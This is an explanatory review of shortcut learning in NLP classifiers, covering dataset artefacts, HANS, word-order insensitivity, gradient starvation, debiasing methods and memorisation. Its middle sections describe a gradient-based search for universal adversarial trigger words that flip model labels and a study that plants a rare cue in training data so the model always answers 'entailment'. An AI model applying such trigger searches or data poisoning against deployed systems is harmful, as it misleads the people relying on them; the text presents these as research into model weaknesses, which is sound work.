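An obvious weakness of the competency assumption is that some words do carry information. A film review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative because of how people write reviews. Pham and colleagues looked up the word in each film review that most influenced a RoBERTa model's answer. When a dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. Their sample contained only reviews that the model had labelled correctly in all five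 shuffled word orders, which favours reviews where a single word indicates the sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues accept the point about "amazing". They argue that the link is useful for sorting reviews but gets in the way of testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, since "amazing" can also appear in sarcasm or after "not". Their definition thus describes what a test should look like, and doesn't imply that a model is wrong to use the word.

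For natural language inference, their assumption is easier to defend, because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Whether "A man is sleeping" is true depends on the man in the premise. But some of the clues are still partly legitimate. A vague statement is true in more situations than a specific one, so "There is an animal" would often follow from a caption even if nobody had used a trick to write it. Gururangan and colleagues also note that going from "dog" in the premise to "animal" in the hypothesis is a genuine inference that a model ought to learn.

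Poliak and colleagues found a similar case in SPR, whose hypotheses concern properties of the things in a sentence. Their hypothesis-only model correctly predicted that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. It could do this without the premise because it had learned something true about experts and campaigns. They treat this as a different kind of bias from "nobody" because it is not an error in language understanding, though it still makes the example useless for testing inference.

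Such knowledge, for example that campaigns are not sentient, also applies to other datasets. But the word "cat" should no longer predict contradiction once the captions are not about dogs.

### From word counts to confident answers

Gardner and colleagues used single-word inputs to test whether models respond to a word linked to a label without meaningful context. They grouped SNLI words by the label for which each had the highest z, then took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest from each group. They gave each word to ALBERT, a BERT-family model trained on SNLI, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. They then averaged the probability that the model assigned to that group's label.

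Compared with the weakly linked words, the strongly linked ones raised that probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the shift for entailment in a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points, perhaps because the model had less data to learn such links from.

No reader could justify a label from one word and a blank, so this is direct evidence that word counts in the data influence answers to meaningless input. But the shifts are moderate. If the model were evenly split, at 33%, on weakly linked words, the average for entailment would be 48% on strongly linked ones, while RoBERTa's average confidence on damaged MNLI text was about 95%. A damaged text usually contains several words, whose effects may add up, but single-word links explain a model's choice of label better than its near-certainty.

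Searches for harmful words support the same conclusion. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looks for words that push a model towards a chosen label when added to any input. The search program starts with "the" and uses gradients to estimate which replacement would most raise the probability of the target label across a batch of examples. It makes that replacement and repeats. Adding "nobody" to the start of each entailed SNLI hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions.

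The word "nobody" does suggest a negation, and a reader might also hesitate over the resulting sentence. That explanation doesn't apply to "championship", which made the same model label 98.4% of entailed hypotheses as neutral.

The search program used the models' gradients rather than word counts, but most of the words it selected had a high PMI. All ten contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile for their label, as were eight of the ten neutral triggers. Only five of the ten entailment triggers were above the 95th percentile, and the entailment triggers were also much less effective. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words, and no fixed word can create that overlap for every premise.

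They also ran the comparison in reverse, starting from the counts. When they put words with a very high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses, the model's accuracy fell from about 89% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". So for SNLI, counting words in the training data is enough to predict which words will mislead a model.

Simple word associations explain little of how added words fool a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages. Wallace and colleagues planted a false answer in each passage, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. The false answer alone fooled the model on 16.9% of "where" questions, and adding the words found by the search raised this to between 43% and 47%. Using words that often appear near true answers of that type instead raised it to only 19.9%, even with the best of twenty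 random combinations.

The type of question explains more of the model's choices. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, the model chose the planted answer for all "who", "when" and "where" questions and for 96% of "why" questions. It had apparently learned to choose a phrase of the right type in a suitable context, much like the model in the Super Bowl example.

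### How little some benchmarks need word order

If single words and word combinations are enough to predict many labels, a model should be able to learn a task from scrambled sentences. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text, then tested it on normal text. It labelled 84.56% of MNLI correctly, compared with 87.31% after normal training. The drop was between one and five points on SNLI, film reviews and a paraphrase dataset. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models rely on spurious correlations, because they do nearly as well without the kind of evidence a person would use.

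This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. RoBERTa was pretrained on a large amount of normal text, so it may have learned about word order before it was trained on the task. It may also have learned to infer the meaning of a shuffled sentence from its words.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then trained them on each task with normal sentences. Average accuracy was only 3.3 points lower than with normal pretraining. On MNLI it fell from 86.08% to 82.64%. On PAWS, whose creators swapped words to make pairs that differ in meaning but share most of their vocabulary, it fell from 94.49% to 89.69%.

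Shuffling leaves each word among the words it normally occurs with. When Sinha and colleagues removed this information too, by filling the training text with words drawn at random according to their frequency, average accuracy fell by 18 points. Pretraining therefore helped with these tasks mainly by teaching the model which words occur together. Word order still mattered, since a model that could not represent word positions scored 63% on MNLI and 57% on PAWS. Models pretrained on shuffled text could still learn what they needed about order from the normal sentences in the second stage.

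Sinha and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are poor tests of language understanding, or understanding depends less on word order than linguists have assumed, because one can often guess from the words alone what situation a sentence describes. The second explanation has some support from research on people, who also tend to choose the plausible meaning of a sentence when its word order implies a different one.

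An experiment by Pham and colleagues gives some support to the first. Before training RoBERTa on a task, they trained it to recognise sentences in which two words had swapped places. These models were about one and a half to two times as sensitive to shuffling as ordinary ones. On a task about whether a text answers a question, for example, they kept 82% of their correct answers after shuffling, while ordinary models kept 91%. Yet their average scores on the normal tests hardly changed, rising by about one point on RTE and by less than 0.2 points on three other tasks, and falling by 0.3 points on film reviews. If models that differ this much in their use of word order get almost the same score on a benchmark, the benchmark isn't measuring that ability well.

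### What an artefact leaves open about the model

A hypothesis-only baseline can prove that a model could score well above chance on the benchmark while ignoring the premise, but not that a model given the premise does ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Of three models that were also given the premise, the best scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as a sign of heavy reliance on artefacts. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction, so the best model must have used a good deal of other information to reach 72.7%.

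Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested whether models use the premise. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then rewrote only the premise so that a different label became correct. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both versions. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert is a contradiction under the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, but an entailment under the rewritten one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

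A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples correctly, compared with 16% for the word-based model, so it clearly used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and its accuracy on the rewritten examples was only 42% when the new premise turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment. In some of its errors, it confidently predicted the old label.

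*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. It found that reliance on partial clues varies with the task and the data. An artefact in a benchmark is a good reason to test a model for the corresponding shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. RoBERTa's use of a sensible premise also doesn't show what it would do with a meaningless one, when the clue in the hypothesis may be the only useful information left.

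### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

It is tempting to conclude that a dataset is sound if a partial-input baseline does no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and made the pair of code words determine the label:

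| Code word in premise | With B in hypothesis | With D in hypothesis | With F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Someone who sees only A can't tell which label is correct, because A occurs with all three, as does every other code word. A hypothesis-only or premise-only model therefore learns nothing from the code words. But a model that sees both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and get every example right without understanding anything. The z-statistic for single words also misses this pattern. If the nine combinations are equally common, each code word appears with each label a third of the time, so its z is zero.

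Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.10% accuracy. Adding a single word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%. With that word, the model correctly answered 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

One of these examples had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added word was "camera". The hypothesis-only model had predicted entailment, but the model with the extra word correctly predicted contradiction. The training examples it treated as most similar described children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses that they were crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact, since a camera doesn't imply that a child isn't crying. It could also be a reasonable guess, because people tend to smile for photographs. Either way, the example had been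 counted as one that a simple clue couldn't solve, because the hypothesis-only model got it wrong.

SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, was designed to prevent such problems by using wrong answers that had fooled a set of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, which saw the full input, later solved the dataset easily. This doesn't prove that BERT used artefacts, since a stronger model may simply be better at language understanding. But the filtering removed only the patterns that those classifiers could find, and may have left others that a stronger model could use.

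## Why do models learn easy cues instead of meaning?

Training changes a network in whatever way lowers its loss, and an easy cue lowers the loss quickly. Once the cue is enough to label most examples correctly, those examples have little further influence on training. The network may then learn little about harder features, such as how two sentences relate. The finished model relies mostly on the cue, so deleting or scrambling the rest of the text barely changes its answer. Researchers have shown these steps in small networks and artificial data, but most of the evidence for language is indirect.

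### From a pattern in the data to a rule in the model

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when the data change. Several shortcuts can be available at once. In their example of classifying pictures of stars and moons, a network could use location or outline, but it could also count white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules work on ordinary test pictures, so neither the training data nor the test score favours the outline.

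A cue in the data becomes a shortcut when the network uses it in place of everything else. The task given to a classifier makes this likely, because the classifier only has to tell the labels apart, not learn what a normal example looks like or whether its parts belong together. If cows in the training pictures usually stand on grass, detecting grass is often enough to identify them. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that labelled green hills with no animals on them as a "herd of grazing sheep". Similarly, a one-word hypothesis such as "sleeping" contains the cue without the sentence that gave it meaning.

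The design of the network also affects which cues it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in a picture, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how completely a network can depend on one feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Their simplest feature needs one cut-off to separate the two labels, while a more complex one needs four because the labels alternate in five bands along a scale. Each feature alone was enough to label every example correctly.

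After training, the researchers replaced one feature's values in the test examples with values from other examples chosen at random, which broke its link to the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the simple feature was removed from the training data.

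The researchers repeated the test with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four image-recognition networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random left their scores essentially unchanged, although one network could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

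Confidence therefore stayed high even when the digit and the photograph pointed to different labels. A program that uses low confidence to detect strange inputs would miss these.

The networks kept relying on the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%, but test accuracy stayed at about 95%. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions without learning the features that would have explained them.

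These datasets are deliberately artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on such data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. They define it for networks with a single hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias. Text is harder to divide into separate features. The word "not" may be a cue for contradiction, but it also contributes to the meaning of its sentence, so nobody can scramble one without affecting the other.

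### How one cue slows the learning of another

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn. Gradient starvation is a possible reason for it. A small example with two labels, +1 and −1, shows the mechanism. The classifier multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The margin m is the score in favour of the correct label: s if the label is +1, and −s if it is −1. The probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with that weight. For a single example, its size is

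$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| = \frac{|x_i|}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Both weights start at zero, so the margin is zero and the fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ) is 1/2. Suppose the first feature alone then raises the margin to 4. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the fraction falls to about 0.018, or 3.6% of its starting size. This fraction is a factor in the gradient for both weights, so the second feature gets almost no further training from this example, although it predicts the label just as reliably as the first.

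Suppose the easy cue is 2 or −2 and the harder feature is 0.5 or −0.5, each with the same sign as the label. During training, the cue's weight grows four times as fast and is multiplied by a value four times as large, so the cue contributes 16 times as much to the margin. When the cue contributes 4, the harder feature contributes 0.25. Trained alone for the same time, the harder feature would have contributed about 1.37, assuming very small training steps.

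| What the classifier receives | Margin | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 4.25 | 98.6% |
| Easy cue only | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| Harder feature only | 0.25 | 56% |
| Harder feature only, after training without the easy cue | 1.37 | 80% |
| Both features, with the easy cue pointing to the wrong label | −3.75 | 2% |

Deleting the harder feature lowers the classifier's probability by less than half a percentage point because training gave that feature so little weight.

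*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths. They studied networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. They proved that when the learning of two features is linked, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

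They also showed that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift of the points, horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them. The network then ignored vertical position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

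Pezeshki and colleagues borrow an example about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move right, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. They note that learning the arrows is harmful only because the network doesn't learn chess as well.

Real language datasets are less extreme because no single word settles every example. When "sleeping" appears in an entailed hypothesis, the cue points to the wrong label. At a margin of −4, the gradient from such an exception is almost twice its starting size, so exceptions strongly influence training. This may be why the SNLI models described earlier still used the premise to some extent. But exceptions don't guarantee that a network learns the better feature, as Shah and colleagues' networks show.

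### Why the rest of the text stops mattering

A cue can also override what a model has learned. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) put a rare quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples, only about 3% of the training data. When they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data and tested it on difficult examples with the mark in front of every hypothesis, it answered "entailment" every time.

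The model's accuracy on ordinary examples without the mark was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on unaltered data, so it had learned the task about as well as usual. The marked examples still had an intact premise and hypothesis, which a reader could have labelled, but the mark outweighed them. If a cue can outweigh a sensible sentence that points to another label, it should also determine the model's answer when someone deletes or scrambles that sentence, although Du and colleagues did not test this.

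Whether damaging the input changes the model's answer therefore depends on the cue. Deleting words changes little if the cue word remains, and shuffling them changes nothing if the rule depends only on which words are present. Either kind of damage can change the answer if it removes the cue or creates another one.

Du and colleagues also looked for cue use in an ordinary BERT model trained on MNLI by estimating which word contributed most to each answer. In 25.3% of the training examples, that word was among the top 5% of words on a measure that combines a word's frequency with its link to a label. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those 5% include many of the most common words in English, which would often rank as the top contributor by chance.

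Their evidence that models learn shortcuts early has a similar weakness. They split MNLI into a shortcut half and a hard half. When BERT trained on the shortcut half first, its loss on new examples fell quickly, then rose when it reached the hard half. But an example counted as a shortcut partly because the model had treated it the same way after one pass through the data as at the end of training, so the researchers had, to some extent, selected these examples for being learned early.

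### A shortcut that ignores word order

The standard demonstration of shortcuts in language is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for Natural Language Inference Systems). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models label a pair as entailment when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They tested this rule and two narrower versions, and counted how many MNLI training examples fit each.

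| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI examples that fit the rule | MNLI examples that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
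| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts for the broader rules include those for the narrower ones. Even the 261 exceptions may not teach a model much. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could account for these by learning a second cue, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction.

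For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. They filled each pattern with different words to make 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and the fourth was BERT. All four were nearly perfect on HANS when the right answer was entailment. When it was not, most accuracies were below 10%, although random guessing between the two options would give 50%. BERT did best overall but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and 49% on hypotheses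 taken from an "if" clause.

The examples are harder for people than ordinary MNLI examples, but people don't make the same errors as the models. Crowd workers scored 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

A rule that counts shared words gives the same result for a sentence and for a list of the same words. Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa with nonsense hypotheses, and one of their results fits such a rule. When the hypothesis was the MNLI premise with its words sorted alphabetically, RoBERTa answered "entailment" 90.5% of the time. When the hypothesis was only the premise's most important word, it did so 80.4% of the time. A person forced to choose might also pick entailment for a sorted copy, so the result doesn't prove that RoBERTa used the rule. HANS is better evidence because the rule gives the wrong answer there.

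### Shared data or shared training?

If a shortcut comes from the data, different networks trained on the same data should make similar mistakes. Feng and colleagues shortened SNLI hypotheses by input reduction on BiMPM, a recurrent network. They then gave 50 of the shortened hypotheses for each of the three labels to the Decomposable Attention model, which has a different design and ignores word order. The two models gave the same answer 81.3% of the time.

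Random answers would match a third of the time, so the shortened texts contain something that both networks learned to use. But interpreting the figure requires two comparisons that Feng and colleagues don't report: how often the two models agree on intact sentences, and how often a model trained on a different dataset would agree with BiMPM on the shortened ones.

Gupta and colleagues compared models that had learned from large amounts of text in different ways and were then trained on MNLI. They applied the nine kinds of damage described earlier to the inputs and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same.

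| Model | Task in the first stage of training | Agreement on damaged MNLI text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fill in hidden words; decide whether one passage follows another | 67.1% |
| ALBERT | Fill in hidden words; put passages in order | 67.6% |
| SpanBERT | Fill in hidden stretches of text; decide whether one passage follows another | 67.6% |
| ELECTRA | Spot words that a program has replaced | 68.8% |
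| BART | Restore hidden text and shuffled sentences | 70.0% |
| XLNet | Predict words in varying orders | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | Fill in hidden words | 71.7% |
| ESIM with GloVe | None, apart from ready-made word representations | 73.5% |
| ESIM with ELMo | Predict the next word | 75.8% |

Every model, including the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, scored between 67% and 76%. The first stage of training can't be the main cause, since ESIM with GloVe keeps its answers about as often without it. MNLI is the obvious common factor. But models with similar scores can keep their answers for different reasons, and some of the damaged texts still contained legitimate clues.

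The models also all learned the labels by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the same simplest feature, and that practically the same small change to the input caused errors in all three. Shared training methods could therefore explain why models agree. Feng and colleagues mainly blame training, because a network that learns only to raise the probability of correct labels doesn't learn to estimate its own uncertainty.

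Comparing trained models can't settle whether the data or the method is responsible, because the models share both. A better test is to change one and keep the other the same.

### Changing the data

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and kept their models and training methods the same. The new examples followed the same patterns as HANS but were not in it, and half of them broke the word-overlap rules. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, but the model that ignores word order still failed where order determines the answer. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI barely changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

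This is good evidence that the original data lacked what BERT needed to learn when the rule fails. BERT already had much of the necessary grammar. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

The models may also have memorised the patterns in the new examples. To check this, the researchers left some patterns out of the added examples and tested the retrained models on the missing patterns. BERT did well on new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But when the added examples lacked passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, it got every such sentence wrong. The training data still included many passives without entailment, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another by learning that a passive means "not entailed".

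*Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), a short survey of the field, reports a similar pattern elsewhere. Researchers have added examples that mirror a cue across labels, so that a word like "not" no longer predicts one answer. These examples reduce a model's dependence on the cue but don't eliminate it.

The network's design also made some difference. When trained on the original MNLI data, the model that worked from a grammatical analysis did better than the first two models on the two narrower rules. The data therefore contained some evidence against those rules that the other designs did not use.

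### Changing the training

Other methods, such as reweighting, keep easy examples instead of filtering them out, but make them count less. Researchers first train a model that can use only the suspected cue, for instance by showing it only the hypothesis. If this model gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1 when they train the main model.

In a method called product of experts, researchers multiply the limited model's probabilities by the main model's during training. Where the cue already gives the right answer, the combined loss is small, so training does little to teach the main model the cue. The method deliberately applies gradient starvation to the cue instead of the harder feature. After training, researchers discard the limited model and use only the main one.

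Du and colleagues compared both methods with their own, LTGR, which trains a copy of a model on softer probabilities for examples where the original seems to rely on a shortcut. In the table, "hard MNLI" contains examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

| How they trained BERT | MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
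| Product of experts | 82.2% | 77.1% | 58.6% |
| LTGR | 84.4% | 77.1% | 58.0% |

The gains are small. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, and these models all still scored close to that. With DistilBERT, product of experts lowered the HANS score from 53.8% to 52.2%.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to shortcuts. When Du and colleagues assigned LTGR's shortcut scores to examples at random, BERT still reached 55.3% on HANS, keeping more than half of the full method's gain. Softer labels may make a model less likely to answer "entailment" in general. Accuracy on the hard MNLI examples fell to 73.7% with random scores, so the correct scores helped there. LTGR also reduced the effect of the planted quotation mark but did not eliminate it. The model labelled 30% of the marked contradictions and 18% of the marked neutral examples correctly, up from zero.

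These language experiments tested accuracy on meaningful sentences. Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Du and colleagues measured how their retrained models responded to shuffled sentences or single words, so it is unclear whether removing shortcuts also removes confident answers to nonsense. An experiment could test this by giving the same texts, intact and damaged, to a model with ordinary training and one with a cue removed, then comparing how often each keeps its answer and how confident it is. If the cue was responsible, the model without it should keep its answer less often. Its confidence could stay high, because another cue might have the same effect or because neither model had learned to be uncertain.

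Pezeshki and colleagues came closest to this experiment, using images. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so even reading every digit correctly would score only 75%. In the test pictures, they reversed the link between colour and label. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. When they replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which keeps one feature from dominating, the test score rose to 68.4%.

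The researchers also gave both networks coloured images with no digit. Both networks usually chose the label that the colour had predicted in training, so the new penalty had not removed the cue. But the ordinary network was completely certain, with an entropy of 0.00, while the network trained with the penalty had an entropy of 0.41 (higher entropy means more uncertainty). Both had the same training data, so the training method must have affected how much confidence a cue alone could produce. The researchers chose their settings using the test images, which makes the gain in accuracy look more dependable than it would be in practice.

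Experiments therefore support both explanations. The data determine which cue is available, which is why different models respond to the same word. The training method influences how much a model relies on that cue instead of other information, and how confident it becomes.

### Shortcuts in chat models

Chat models learn from far more varied text than SNLI or MNLI, and most users describe a task to them instead of training them on labelled examples. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on HANS and on altered versions of MNLI. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 correctly judged every pair in which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise but does not follow from it. It scored 73.5% and 80.0% on pairs that test the two narrower rules. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the same three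 kinds of pair.

GPT-4 was more vulnerable to irrelevant negations. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. These phrases are true, so they don't change the correct label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The word "not" was probably only part of the reason, because repeating phrases such as "and red is red", which contain no negation, also reduced its accuracy, to 67.4%.

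The researchers conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason step by step, but their results only partly support this. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the LLaMA 2 models' scores for rejecting misleading word overlap fell with size, from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6%. Without solved examples, they all scored between 40% and 43%, and GPT-4 did better than any of them. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 80.0% to 94.0% on grammatical units but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on unbroken stretches.

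Models can rely on easy cues when they give practical advice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, started from a question that spread on social media that February: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Six of the seven open-weight models they tested (models whose weights anyone can download) favoured walking.

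Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash trip with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. If a model had fully accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash, distance would not have affected its answer about that trip. But in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. This resembles the two-feature classifier above, where an easy cue and a harder feature each contribute to the score and the larger contribution determines the decision. The result doesn't show that gradient starvation was the cause, because the study examined the models' answers and not their training.

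A correct answer can also come from a different cue, such as a general tendency to choose the cautious option. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For instance, someone needs to move a lamp instead of a couch. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Chose the demanding option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed |
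|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the questions with a hidden requirement, but chose the demanding option in 18% of the trials without one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as the human raters at telling the two versions apart. The comparison slightly favours people because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

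All these questions make sense, so the results don't directly measure how the models respond to nonsense. But they show why a repair needs testing both on questions where the hidden requirement applies and on questions where it doesn't. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine percentage points on a larger set of questions with hidden requirements, but on the paired questions it made the model no better at recognising when the requirement applied. BERT's errors on passive sentences after retraining may have had a similar cause, since it seems to have learned a new default answer that was wrong when the examples changed.

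## Is overfitting the cause?

Overfitting is not the main cause in the older text classifiers, although it probably adds to their confidence. It matters more for some recent models, which can answer incomplete test questions because the full versions were in their training data.

"Overfitting" can mean three things, and each needs its own test. A model may memorise its training examples instead of learning something that applies to new ones. It may keep lowering its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme, until they no longer match how often it is right. Or its developers may fit it to a particular benchmark, so that its score there overstates what it can do elsewhere.

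### Memorising the training examples

Models that do well on new examples, as a model that had merely memorised its training examples would not, still give confident answers to nonsense. They do so even on texts whose answers they had no chance to memorise. Feng and colleagues shortened examples from validation sets, which the models had not trained on. The models answered 77% of the SQuAD questions, 86% of the SNLI pairs and 62% of the VQA questions correctly. The Tesla question was one of these validation examples. Gupta and colleagues also damaged validation texts, most of which their RoBERTa model labelled correctly when they were intact.

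*Memory Dial* (2026) tests the effect of deliberately increasing memorisation. On the Turkish part of XCOPA, a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect, the strongest setting raised accuracy from 55.8% to 63.4% on questions the model had seen, but only from 55.6% to 56.4% on unseen questions.

A shortcut doesn't create a gap between training and test scores, because a random split leaves the same cues in both sets. Good test scores are therefore evidence against simple memorisation, but they can't rule out shortcuts.

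Finding memorised text in a model also does not prove that the model overfits. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that large language models memorise some text even after developers have removed most duplicates from the training data. Memorising can help a model deal with rare cases.

### How memorised exceptions can protect a shortcut

Memorisation could still contribute indirectly. Exceptions to a shortcut normally push a network towards learning a better rule. But if the network can memorise an exception, such as an entailed hypothesis that contains "sleeping", it can reduce its loss without learning that rule.

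Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They compare the task to telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The feature representing the animal always indicated the label. The one representing the background was easier to learn, but matched the label in only 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples.

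In one version, the examples contained only the background and the animal. The model first relied on the background, then switched to the animal because it had no other way to fit the 10% of examples with unusual backgrounds. In the other version, each example also had its own random noise, like the irrelevant details of a photograph. The model used this noise to memorise the unusual examples and continued to rely on the background. It fitted the training data perfectly in both versions, but in the second it failed on new examples with unusual backgrounds. The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear classifiers.

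The noise that identifies a training example doesn't recur in new text, so a model of this kind falls back on its shortcut there. It would presumably do the same with a damaged text, but Bayat and colleagues did not test that.

Larger networks can memorise more, so the problem might grow with size. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested networks of different sizes on recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender. The researchers measured error separately for each combination of hair colour and gender. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. In artificial data, increasing the size no longer raised worst-group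 error when the researchers removed the misleading feature or made the groups equally large.

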